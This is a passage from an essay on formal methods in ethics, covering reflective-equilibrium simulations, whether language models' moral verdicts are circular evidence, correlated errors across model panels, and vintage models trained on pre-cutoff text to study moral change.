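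Lehalle makes a similar point about mathematics. Mathematicians had agreed that the Navier–Stokes problem was important long before anyone solved it, but researchers usually have to persuade their colleagues that a question is worth asking. Lehalle also wants mathematicians to identify a proof's weak links, which keep the result from being stronger, and its strong links, which others can reuse. In an impossibility theorem about ethics, the weakest link might be the premise that its opponents would reject first. Total and average utilitarians would name different premises in the theorem about mere addition, which is one reason it is interesting.

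Translating premises faithfully is also difficult. *EconCSLib* (2026), a library of economics and computer science papers translated into Lean with AI help, records separately whether Lean has checked the proofs and whether a person has reviewed the translated statements. For one paper, it contains 14,624 lines of code and a complete formal proof, but nobody had reviewed any of the 30 statements. Lean guarantees that the formal statements are theorems, but if one of them differs from the paper's claim, Lean has checked a proof of a different claim.

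When a solver gives a surprising result, it can be hard to tell where a mistake would be. Hayashida's *Mapping the SAT/UNSAT Frontier of Sen's Liberal Paradox* lists the places it could be: the specification of the axioms, their encoding for the solver, the proof, or the example that the solver reports. Hayashida's system, which covers two people and four options, checks these separately.

In ethics, even a careful translation can be controversial. Parent and Benzmüller's logic expresses "A+ is at least as good as A" as "A+ is permitted, given A or A+". In ordinary moral language these are different claims. Many people think that a couple may have another child without thinking that the world will be at least as good if they do. The logic can treat the claims as the same because it defines "permitted" as compatible with one of the best worlds. But someone who accepts the formal premise because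 it sounds like a claim about permission has accepted a claim about how good the worlds are. A researcher could catch such misunderstandings by asking someone who hasn't seen the original argument to translate the formal version back into English.

Formalization can also reveal premises that experts have overlooked. Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, which economists have built on for decades, implies that two rational people with the same starting beliefs can't knowingly disagree about how probable something is. Fortune reported that when the company Axiom Math formalized the theorem, its system flagged an assumption that Aumann had stated but never proved.

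### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

Philosophers usually rely on reflective equilibrium to decide which conflicting statements to give up, but descriptions of the method are often vague. Beisbart and colleagues turned it into a procedure a computer can carry out.

Their formal model starts with a fixed pool of sentences, their negations, and the logical relations between them. A person's commitments are the sentences they currently accept, which may conflict. A theory is a consistent set of principles from the same pool. The model uses three measures of how well the commitments and the theory fit together, each with a maximum of 1. Let N be the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations.

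- Account = 1 − (d/N)². To get d, add 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for every implication of the theory on which the person has no view.
- Systematicity = 1 − ((p − 1)/q)², where p is the number of principles and q is the number of sentences that follow from them, including the principles themselves. A single principle always scores 1.
- Faithfulness = 1 − (e/N)², where e is the number of initial commitments that the person has dropped or reversed.

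The overall score is a weighted sum,

Z = αA × account + αS × systematicity + αF × faithfulness,

with weights that add up to 1. The computer first finds the theory with the highest Z for the current commitments. It then keeps that theory fixed and finds the commitments with the highest Z. It alternates between these steps until nothing changes. The process always ends, because Z never falls and there are only finitely many combinations.

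Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives a small example with four sentences about killing one person to save five:

- s1: A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to save five hostages.
- s2: The bystander at the switch may divert the trolley.
- s3: The bystander on the bridge must not push the man.
- s4: A person must let five die if saving them requires killing one.

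The last sentence implies the first and third and contradicts the second. Suppose someone starts with the first three sentences as commitments, and the weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The table compares the leading options at each step.

| Step | Option | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a theory | s4 alone | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
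| | s1, s2 and s3 as separate principles | 0.994 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.909 |
| Revise the commitments | Add s4 but keep s2 | 0.938 | 1 | 1 | 0.966 |
| | Add s4 and reverse s2 | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

The first step selects the general principle because one principle is more systematic than three, although it conflicts with the judgment about the switch. The second step drops that judgment, and after that no change improves the score. The person now believes that the bystander must not divert the trolley. Thomson reached the same conclusion in a 2008 article, the original source of these sentences, where she abandoned her earlier view that the bystander may divert it.

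The result depends heavily on the weights. In this example, the person adopts the general principle in the first step only if the weight on systematicity is more than 0.4 times the weight on account. With weights of 0.46, 0.10 and 0.44, which Freivogel also used in some simulations, the person adopts the three judgments as separate principles, keeps all of them, and rejects the general principle. So two people with the same judgments and the same logic can disagree about the switch because one cares more about simplicity.

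Beisbart and colleagues consider whether the weights could be part of the method, vary with the topic, or be up to each person. In the last case, the method gives little guidance on whether a utilitarian should accept pushing someone off the footbridge. The formal model also treats all initial commitments as equally important, so it penalizes dropping the belief that torture is wrong as much as dropping a hesitant verdict about a trolley case. Beisbart and colleagues say that weights for individual commitments would be easy to add, but someone would have to choose those too.

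### Do different starting points lead to the same place?

Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium is too permissive, because people who start with different judgments may reach different equilibria. Freivogel tested this with 13,000 randomly generated sets of logical relations among seven sentences, each with two random sets of initial commitments, for a total of 26,000 starting points. Freivogel counted only full equilibria, in which no other combination of theory and commitments scores higher and the theory implies exactly those commitments.

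The process could reach at least one full equilibrium from 13,621 of the starting points. For 77 percent of these, it could reach only one. For the rest, random choices between equally good options could lead to different ones. Two people starting from different places agreed much less often. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, but both led to the same one in only 648 (27 percent).

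Even so, the process often reduced conflict. Two sets of commitments are compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction. Only 7 percent of the pairs of initial sets were compatible, compared with 31 percent of the pairs of final sets. The process occasionally created conflict, making 17 percent of the initially compatible pairs incompatible. Putting more weight on systematicity produced more agreement, probably because few theories are very simple and also imply a lot.

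Freivogel also tested the complaint that the method can justify anything. For 30 sets of logical relations, Freivogel ran the process from all 2,186 possible sets of initial commitments. Typically 870 of them led to full equilibria, but to only about 22 different ones. Still, in all 30 cases, every sentence and its negation each belonged to at least one equilibrium, so any belief about a single sentence could be justified from some starting point.

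Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium supports a limited pluralism, in which several moral views can be justified but most can't. A critic who thinks that moral questions have one right answer could take the same numbers as proof that coherence isn't enough. The simulations used abstract symbols with random logical connections, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real moral disagreements would disappear. Real people may start with far more views in common than randomly generated positions do, but they also have to deal with far more than seven sentences.

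The simulated people also never talked to each other, and Freivogel suggests that learning about other people's equilibria might lead to further revisions. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, used a different formal model, in which every individual was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium and there were many constraints on how they deliberated. It was still surprisingly difficult for a community to settle on a small number of equilibria.

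## If the training data already contain our intuitions, is the test circular?

Reflective equilibrium can make one person's moral views coherent, but two people with coherent views may still disagree. Moral evidence independent of both people could help. A language model's output may not be independent, because developers train these models on text full of human moral judgments. Suppose a philosopher argues for a principle from those judgments, then cites a model's output as further support. If the output supports the principle only because the model learned from the same judgments, the argument is circular.

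### Five ways for the answer to get in

The most literal kind of circularity is contamination, where the training data include the vignette and its published answers. In *A moral Turing test*, two old versions of GPT-3.5 judged dilemmas from a published study by Greene and colleagues. Like people, they accepted a sacrifice more readily in impersonal cases such as the trolley than in personal ones such as the footbridge. They may have learned a general human aversion to personal force or reproduced the published answers.

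Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, checked for contamination more directly. They took four psychological questionnaires, including one based on moral foundations theory, hid the most informative word in each item and asked 21 models to supply it. The models found the right word 39 percent of the time on average, and GPT-5 found it 79 percent of the time. When models were given only the questionnaire's name and the item's number, the average model's reconstruction was no closer to the original than a short definition of the trait, but GPT-5's was much closer. A researcher could check the footbridge case the same way by hiding the detail that the man is large. Since models may guess a hidden word from its context, it would help to hide words in newly written cases too and compare the success rates.

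New cases, like those in the rewording test, don't remove the circularity if the training text contains the common intuition itself. A model can learn from novels and court reports that people recoil from shoving a stranger to his death, even if its training text never mentions the footbridge case. In *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, Dolan (2026) reports that models tend to overestimate the moral concerns of Western countries and underestimate those of other countries. A likely reason is that Western writing dominates the models' training data.

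One check is to put the same case to a model in several languages, as *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) does. If the verdict changes, something other than the facts of the case is affecting it. An unchanged verdict is less informative, because the model was trained on all the languages and may apply what it learned in one to another. Vintage models, which are trained only on text from before a chosen date, give researchers more control over the training data.

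The training text can also contain ethical theories and the stock objections to them. When a model objects to utilitarianism with the surgeon who kills one patient to save five, it is repeating an example that philosophers have discussed for decades. Psychological theories have the same problem. Han and colleagues had models identify which trait or moral foundation each questionnaire item measures. The models averaged 0.94 out of 1, while guessing among five categories would score about 0.2. GPT-5 could also tailor its answers to produce almost any score the researchers requested. So answers that fit the five moral foundations neatly are poor evidence for the theory, because the model's training data may include the pattern the theory predicts. A better check is to look for the categories without supplying them, and Reblitz-Richardson found almost no trace of the foundations that way. To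 test whether a model can criticize theories or only recite criticisms, a philosopher could invent a theory with no literature and ask the model for objections.

Post-training can instil further values. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the same base models on different datasets and tracked their answers to 550 questions about contested topics. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots, raised the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of the training. Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, raised that probability by only 0.01, but raised the probability of support for immigration by 0.15. Nobody designed either dataset to teach a view on immigration. Developers can also instil views deliberately, as An and Du did with their utilitarian and deontological models.

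Comparing a model before and after post-training can help show whether a bias comes from the original training data or from post-training. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* used this comparison to trace the preference for inaction to chatbot training. But a fair comparison is difficult because base models can't hold a conversation. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) had both versions of a model complete the same plain text, but warned that this format gives a misleading picture of chat models.

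Finally, the model grading the answers may have the same background as the model being tested. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) graded models on multiple-choice questions using a leading model's answers instead of the known correct ones. This made weaker models look more accurate than they were, especially those from the same company as the leading model, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever both models had made the same mistake. In ethics, An and Du took their utilitarian labels from Claude, so another Claude model would probably have an advantage on their test.

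People can detect this by grading a sample of the answers without seeing the model's grades. Bhatia and colleagues had two team members check 100 of GPT-4o's classifications, and they agreed with 92 percent of them. The sample should include answers that the grader approved, since shared mistakes would be among them.

### What an endorsement adds

Suppose a model passes every check except that it learned morality from people. Let T be the claim that a certain moral principle is true, H the human judgments already known, and E the model's endorsement of the principle. The core of the objection is this:

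1. E depends on T only through H.
2. So, given H, the model is just as likely to endorse the principle if it is false as if it is true: P(E | T, H) = P(E | not-T, H).
3. Evidence that is equally likely either way shouldn't change anyone's confidence.
4. So E adds nothing to H.

The third step follows from Bayes' rule, which can be written in terms of odds:

P(T | E, H) / P(not-T | E, H) = [P(E | T, H) / P(E | not-T, H)] × [P(T | H) / P(not-T | H)].

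If the two probabilities in the first bracket are equal, their ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

Suppose a philosopher is 50 percent confident that nobody may kill one person as a means of saving others. The philosopher thinks a survey would support this principle 80 percent of the time if it is true and 40 percent of the time if it is false. A survey does support it, which raises the philosopher's confidence to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 67 percent. Then a model endorses the principle too. This model endorses 95 percent of the principles that people support and 10 percent of those they don't, whether or not the principles are true. Since people support this principle, the model was 95 percent likely to endorse it whether it is true or false, so the philosopher should remain 67 percent confident.

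Someone who mistook the model's endorsement for independent evidence would raise their confidence again, from 67 to 78 percent. The model endorses a true principle with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78, and a false one with probability 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.44. Multiplying the odds of 2 to 1 by 0.78 / 0.44 gives about 3.5 to 1, or 78 percent. The extra 11 points come from counting the survey twice. However, a person who had never seen the survey could reasonably go from 50 to 64 percent, because for them the model's endorsement would be indirect evidence of what people think.

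Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, made the same argument about human authorities. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement gives us no extra reason to believe it. Nor does the agreement of someone who adopts only 80 percent of the guru's opinions, provided that they are just as likely to adopt a false one as a true one. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Zach Barnett argues that if anyone could have known in advance that twenty thinkers would agree, their shared belief is worth only as much as one thinker's. Researchers could apply this idea by using surveys to predict a model's verdicts before asking for them, since the verdicts can add less when the predictions are more accurate.

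In *When experts disagree*, David Coady objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general. One possible exception is a follower who chose the guru because of the guru's long record of being right. The follower's loyalty then reflects some checking, and may be informative to someone who doesn't know the record.

For language models, the easiest premise to challenge is that E depends on T only through H. Models' answers do not just copy human opinion. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) reports that the moral preferences of 15 models differed significantly from those of both lay people and scholars. But such differences could come from a quirk of post-training, which is no more likely to favour true principles than false ones. For the premise to fail in a way that helps the test, something other than the known judgments must make a model more likely to endorse what is true.

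In mathematics, automatic checking lets a model learn from correct results that nobody had written down. Moral verdicts have no such check. A model can still reason from moral premises to a conclusion that nobody has drawn, and sound reasoning is a connection to the truth, although the premises usually come from people.

Even a weak connection between the model's verdict and the truth can matter. Suppose that, given the survey result, the model endorses the principle 95 percent of the time if it is true but only 76 percent of the time if it is false, because the model sometimes detects a flaw that people missed. An endorsement then raises the philosopher's confidence from 67 to 71 percent, while a rejection lowers it to 29 percent. When a model usually agrees with people, its disagreements are more informative than its agreements, as long as they don't come from noise or post-training.

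### Twenty models with the same mistakes

Asking many models is an obvious way to get more evidence, but it helps little if they make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of n models gives a rating equal to the correct one plus an error. The errors have the same variance, and the correlation between any two models' errors is r. The variance of the average error is then (1 + (n − 1)r) / n times that of a single error, whereas with m independent models it would be 1/m times. Setting the two equal shows that the n models are worth

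n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. At r = 0.9, 20 models are worth 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.9) = 1.1. As n grows, the number approaches 1/r, so a large panel is hardly better than a small one. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out such limits long before language models existed.

| Correlation between errors | 5 models | 20 models | 1,000 models |
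|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.39 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The average correlation of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Choosing models from different companies made little difference, and the two with the most similar errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, come from different companies. Having the models reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges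 Worth?*, found that 32 models provided only 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes on similar tasks.

Correlations are higher in some other tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average. The figure was 0.78 after the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen, so contamination doesn't explain the correlation. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of 15 small models on estimation questions correlated at 0.83, or between 0.6 and 0.7 on measures less affected by extreme values. Better models may make the problem worse, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors.

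None of these tasks is moral, and nobody can calculate r for disputed moral questions without knowing the right answers. Researchers can correlate models' moral verdicts, but accurate judges would also agree with one another. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports weak or even negative correlations between some pairs of models. Seror did find a shared core in several models' moral choices, but thinks it may come from regularities in their training data and doesn't treat it as a sign of a moral faculty.

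The formula also doesn't detect any error that all models make by the same amount on every question, because adding a constant doesn't change a correlation. If every model rates every lie one point too harshly, a panel could look diverse and still be wrong about lying.

Kohli's result matters even when models disagree with most people. He counted an answer as an error when it differed from the human majority, so the correlated errors he found were correlated departures from majority opinion. If 20 models all answered that it is permissible to push the man off the footbridge, we should not count their answers as 20 independent disagreements with the majority.

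### People learn morality from others too

Parents, teachers, religions and stories also shape human intuitions, and evolution probably does as well. If a model's verdicts are worthless because it learned them from a culture, ours seem to be worthless too.

Philosophers have long debated whether the origins of our moral beliefs undermine them. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate the issue with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. In the example, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill that made you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection resembles the pill because it favoured beliefs that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they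 were true. Some of these arguments target particular beliefs, such as the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and others target all of morality.

If all human moral judgments are unreliable, a model can't make them reliable by learning from them. The same is true when an argument targets only a particular judgment. Suppose a pill made you believe that baobabs are Australian, and you wrote this in a guidebook before finding out about the pill. A reader who learned it from your book would have no better reason to believe it than you do. If Greene is right that people's judgment about the footbridge case is unreliable, a model that learned the judgment from them has the same problem.

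So the comparison with human learning shows that a verdict learned from others isn't worthless, but it doesn't refute the likelihood argument, which concerns how much one verdict adds to others we have already counted. A model and the people whose writing it learned from are not fully independent sources of evidence about morality, just as two siblings with the same upbringing are not.

People also have more ways to correct what they learn. A child who has heard that teasing is harmless may tease a friend and see the friend cry. Models read many accounts of such moments, but these are also human testimony. People's errors also seem less alike than models' errors, at least outside ethics. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people was worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many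 as the nine models. But that comparison favours people because the answer key was the majority human view, so a mistake most people shared would count as correct.

The objection is weaker if moral facts depend on human attitudes. Dale and Saad describe constructivism, on which the moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would produce from people's actual moral attitudes. Human judgments would then help determine the moral facts as well as provide evidence about them. A model might discover a moral fact by carrying out the procedure more thoroughly than anyone has, even though all its material came from people. A philosopher who believes slavery would be wrong even if everybody approved of it can't accept this reply.

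### Judgments that nobody has compared

A philosopher knows only a tiny part of what people have written about morality. In the likelihood argument, H stands for the judgments the philosopher already knows. If the model's endorsement, E, also reflects judgments the philosopher has never read, it can add information to H even if the model has no moral insight of its own.

Suppose doctors, soldiers and lifeguards have each written about whom to save first, and hardly anyone has read all three. A philosopher might use a model to find that all three groups accept leaving one person to die to save five, but only the soldiers accept causing a death for the same purpose. This pattern would be new evidence for the philosopher. Similarly, Goldman says that a second opinion counts as further evidence if its holder has examined the first expert's reasons and considered objections that the expert overlooked.

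This is a good reply to the charge that models can only repeat what we already know, but it has two limits. First, a summary of human judgment, however complete, can't correct a mistake that runs through all the judgments it summarizes. Second, once the philosopher has used a model to find the pattern, they can check it against the original passages. Those passages are then the evidence, and the model's output adds nothing to them. This second limit is also an advantage, because the argument no longer depends on trusting a model.

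### Which uses are affected?

The likelihood argument applies only when a researcher treats a model's answer as evidence that a moral principle is true. A researcher who instead wants to predict how people answer moral questions needs the model to depend on human judgments. Circularity can still spoil a test of those predictions, because a model that had memorized the vignettes would look better at predicting new answers than it is.

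Using machine learning to find the principles behind human verdicts also avoids circularity if the results are treated as psychology. It becomes circular if someone presents the fitted principle as independent support for the verdicts it was fitted to. When models serve as test beds, the result is about what a theory implies, and a philosopher can check it by applying the theory by hand. The main dangers are that the model repeats the standard answer from the literature instead of applying what it learned from the training examples, or that the grader misreads the theory in the same way as the model. Contradictions are the safest results because anyone can check the derivation. However, a model trained on the famous objections may keep suggesting conflicts that philosophers already know.

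The circularity objection is strongest against artificial intuitions. The case for them in *Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* depends on models escaping the confusions and irrelevant influences that sway people. A model that escaped these would be a clearer guide to what people would think without them, which could be useful new information. But it could still share a prejudice that people hold calmly and with a full understanding of the case. So if we already know what people think after careful reflection, a model's agreement should carry little weight. If a model instead condemned a practice that almost all its training text accepts, as an abolitionist might have in a slave-owning society, copying the majority couldn't explain the verdict. If post-training couldn't explain it either, the model's reasons would deserve a close look.

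## Can models trained on restricted text break the circle?

A model's condemnation of a practice would be easier to interpret if nobody in its training text had condemned that practice. Researchers could train a model on text that doesn't contain a later moral view, then give it arguments or a chance to reflect and see whether it reaches that view. If it did, it could not have copied the view from anyone.

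The simplest restriction is a cutoff date, which is what vintage models use. In the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans suggests using such models to study scientific invention, for instance by testing whether a model trained on text up to 1600 could come up with ideas such as Newton's laws. Physicists could recognize success because they know how well those laws work. In ethics, researchers can only compare the model's conclusion with what people later came to believe, and they still have to argue that those people were right.

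A cutoff date also removes only part of the circularity. If a model trained on nineteenth-century text endorsed a view that spread in the twentieth century, its endorsement would be independent of the people who adopted the view later, so it could add some support to their judgments. But the endorsement would still be influenced by assumptions that people made in both centuries.

### Models with a cutoff date

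One of the largest vintage models is Talkie-1930, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) lists the sources as books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court cases. The developers had to transcribe almost all of this text from scans. They used conventional text-recognition software because newer AI systems can insert modern facts into what they transcribe. They also trained a second model with the same architecture and training budget on modern web text. Researchers can use this model as a control.

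*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. Other developers have made vintage models in Polish (*Wieszcz-XIX*, 2026) and classical Chinese (*Lüshi-1840*, 2026).

In 2024, before most such models existed, the behavioural scientists Michael Varnum, Kurt Gray and colleagues proposed using historical models to simulate participants from populations that nobody can survey any more. They hoped the models would reproduce the "collective mentality" of the people who wrote the text. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) are more cautious, because surviving writing is a biased sample of past life and compressing it into a model may hide differences between the writers. Models of living people already show too little disagreement, and if historical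 models do the same, researchers cannot use new surveys to correct the error.

Vintage models do pick up the prejudices of their period. *Wieszcz-XIX* reports that two of its Polish models, when prompted with the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", continued it as an antisemitic newspaper column, and one included invented population figures. An experiment on moral change needs models with such prejudices, because a model that starts with modern views can't be used to test whether it would come to hold them.

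### Tracking moral change

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a set of tests around texts from 1221 to 2022. They trained separate copies of Llama 3, in its 8 and 70 billion parameter sizes, on the text of each century, which produced 18 models for nine centuries. The models serve as stand-ins for the people of each century, but they aren't vintage models, since Llama 3 had already learned from modern text. The researchers measured the models' values with 5,104 questions covering 19 dimensions, and compared any two models by the cosine between their lists of 19 scores.

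Three tasks use the stand-ins. In PG-Follow, an AI system learns from the preferences of each century's stand-in and has to match that century's values. In PG-Predict, it scores higher the closer it comes to the values of later centuries. In PG-Coevolve, the stand-in also learns from the AI system's answers, so researchers can see whether the system speeds up moral change or holds it back.

Qiu and colleagues tried two approaches to these tasks. One simply retrains the system on each new century's preferences. The other projects past changes in preferences one or two centuries ahead and trains the system on the projection. Simple retraining had the best score on PG-Follow, 7.03 out of at most 9. It also did best on PG-Predict, where projection ought to help, scoring 31.7 to the best projection's 31.3. Projection narrowly won on PG-Coevolve, 39.0 to 38.6. The researchers call these results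 exploratory and acknowledge that their stand-ins reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

Even perfect scores on ProgressGym would show only that a system can predict moral change. The benchmark uses later values as the target whatever they are, so a system would be rewarded for correctly predicting a new prejudice. None of the tasks tests whether good arguments lead from the old values to the new ones.

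In *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues trace moral change concept by concept. Psychologists can ask people today which words come to mind when they hear "smoking", and count how many are moral terms such as "bad". Nobody collected such data in the 1850s, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate it from historical text. The network produced moral histories for more than 20,000 concepts over 150 years. Its estimates correlated with real word associations from 2011 to 2018 at 0.67 for how morally charged a concept is and 0.68 for whether the associations are good or bad.

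For earlier decades there are only indirect checks, such as the finding that countries become more morally charged when they are at war. The method shows that a concept's moral associations changed, but not whether anyone had a good reason to change them. It could still help researchers planning an experiment choose a cutoff date before the change, by showing roughly when the change began.

### Twelve moral questions for Talkie

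Only Yakura and colleagues seem to have published a vintage model's answers to a set of moral questions. They took 12 questions from old Gallup polls and the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and turned them into unfinished sentences. The topics included contraception, the death penalty, interracial marriage and whether a married woman should take a paid job if her husband can support her. They had Talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 complete each sentence repeatedly, and counted the side each model took most often as its answer.

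The two models took opposite sides on 10 of the 12 questions. Talkie's chosen answer called interracial marriage "unsuccessful", on the grounds that racial differences prevent harmony. But this count overstates how far the models differ on moral questions in general, because the researchers looked for contested topics and picked the General Social Survey questions partly for how much opinion on them had changed. GPT-5.5 also avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 initial answers, so the researchers made it choose. Talkie's answers on euthanasia and the physical punishment of children fell on both sides.

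Talkie's verdicts aren't a reliable guide to public opinion either. They matched the majority in the oldest available Gallup poll on five of eight questions, and coin flips would match at least five 36 percent of the time. The polls date from 1936 or later, so opinion may have shifted between the writing of Talkie's training text and the polls.

The main experiment measured people's views, not Talkie's. Yakura and colleagues randomly assigned 240 participants to interact with either Talkie or GPT-5.5. Before and after the interaction, participants rated how much people of 100 years ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7 among those who used Talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who used GPT-5.5.

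Some participants argued with Talkie, pointing out that its answers endorsed equality in general but not for particular groups. This is a promising way to test whether a vintage model can reason its way to a later view. However, the researchers did not measure whether these arguments changed Talkie's verdicts, and no published experiment appears to have measured this for any vintage model.

### A test of moral argument

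Such an experiment could start with another of the 12 topics, whether a school may employ an openly homosexual teacher. Researchers would train three models of the same size: a restricted model on text up to 1930 with every defence of homosexuality removed, a second on the same text with those defences left in, and a third on modern text. Each would need several training runs, so that chance variation in one run didn't decide the result.

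The researchers would then measure how likely each model is to approve of dismissing a good teacher for being homosexual, after it has read one of the following:

| Text before the question | Purpose |
|---|---|
| An unrelated passage | Measures the starting verdict |
| Premises from the period that support keeping the teacher, without the conclusion | Tests argument |
| The model's own verdicts on similar cases, with a request to make them consistent | Tests reflection |
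| Equally persuasive premises for an arbitrary conclusion, such as dismissing left-handed teachers | Measures suggestibility |

The premises for keeping the teacher might be that schools should judge teachers by their teaching, and that private conduct is nobody else's business if it harms no one. John Stuart Mill defended something like the second premise in 1859, so it wouldn't introduce modern ideas. The experimenters know which view won, and might argue for it more skilfully without meaning to. People who don't know the purpose of the study should therefore rate both arguments, and the researchers should use only pairs with similar ratings.

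Suppose the restricted model's probability of siding with the teacher rises from 10 to 45 percent after the real argument. If its probability of accepting the arbitrary conclusion also rises, from 10 to 30 percent, then suggestibility could account for 20 of the 35 percentage points, and only the other 15 are evidence that the argument's content mattered.

One topic isn't enough, because a model that became more permissive after any discussion would pass. The researchers should include about 20 topics, including some on which opinion later became stricter. Compulsory sterilization of people considered unfit is a good example, since many educated people supported it in 1930 and hardly anyone does now. If the direction of the model's shifts were unrelated to later history, the shifts would match the later change in opinion on 15 or more of 20 independent topics only about 2 percent of the time.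 Topics such as women's employment and women in high office are closely related, though, so the researchers should count them as one topic.

### What the results would mean for moral progress

*Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) contrasts two theories of how moral values change. On the Arc of History Theory, cultures slowly and unevenly move towards better values. On the Random Walk Theory, values drift, and each generation approves of the values it happens to have. Schwitzgebel imagines 26 values, each measured from −1 to +1. If the correct level of one of them is +0.8, the arc theory predicts that cultures starting at −0.6 will tend to rise and that cultures near +0.8 will tend to stay there. The random walk theory predicts no lasting trends and no levels that are hard to leave.

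If the restricted model moved towards the later view on most topics, and did so much more after real arguments than after arbitrary ones, the random walk theory would look less plausible for those topics. People in 1930 would already have had the premises they needed to reach the later view. This would support a modest claim of progress, namely that people who changed their minds were following reasons they already accepted and not just fashion. It wouldn't show that the later view is true, because both periods might share a false premise.

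If the only model to change its position were the one whose training text included the dissenters' writing, the explanation might be that people changed their minds by listening to those whom the old rules harmed. That would be a respectable form of progress, but the model might also have copied the dissenters, and the circularity would return. If the models changed their positions just as much after arbitrary arguments, the result would show only that they are suggestible, as the small models in *Incoherent by Design?* were.

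Researchers could also repeat the experiment with models trained on English, Polish and Chinese archives. If the models moved from different starting points towards the same view, that would resemble the pull that the arc theory predicts, though shared features of human psychology could also cause it. If they moved apart, that would better fit a random walk or the limited pluralism that Freivogel found in simulations of reflective equilibrium.

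If the procedure worked on past moral changes, philosophers would also have a reason to try it on a model trained on today's text, to look for views that people may later regret. They would still have to judge the resulting arguments, since they couldn't yet check whether people later came to accept them.

A failure to move would be the hardest result to interpret, because vintage models are weak. Luo and colleagues tested several on easy grade-school science questions, where guessing would score about 25 percent, and on famous events from before each model's cutoff.

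| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Science questions correct | Earlier events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% | 0.0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 33.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 6.2% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | |

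(For the three largest vintage models, the science scores are for base models and the recall scores are for versions tuned to follow instructions.) A model that gets nearly half of these science questions wrong could easily miss the point of a moral argument. Researchers should also give it arguments of the same length about non-moral subjects. If it can't follow those, its failure to follow the moral ones means little.

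More text would help, but the supply of old text is finite. *Vintage Large Language Models* suggests training a weak model on clean period text, having it write variations on real documents, and then training a better model on those variations. This adds no modern text, but it may multiply the weak model's mistakes.

### Modern text in old models

Text from after the cutoff date can still get into the training data. Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks they found to a dating error in library records. For a journal or other series, the recorded date can be the year of the first volume, so later volumes of a series that began before 1913 passed the filter. A collection meant to contain only pre-1913 text therefore included material about the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Talkie could also identify who was US president in 1936.

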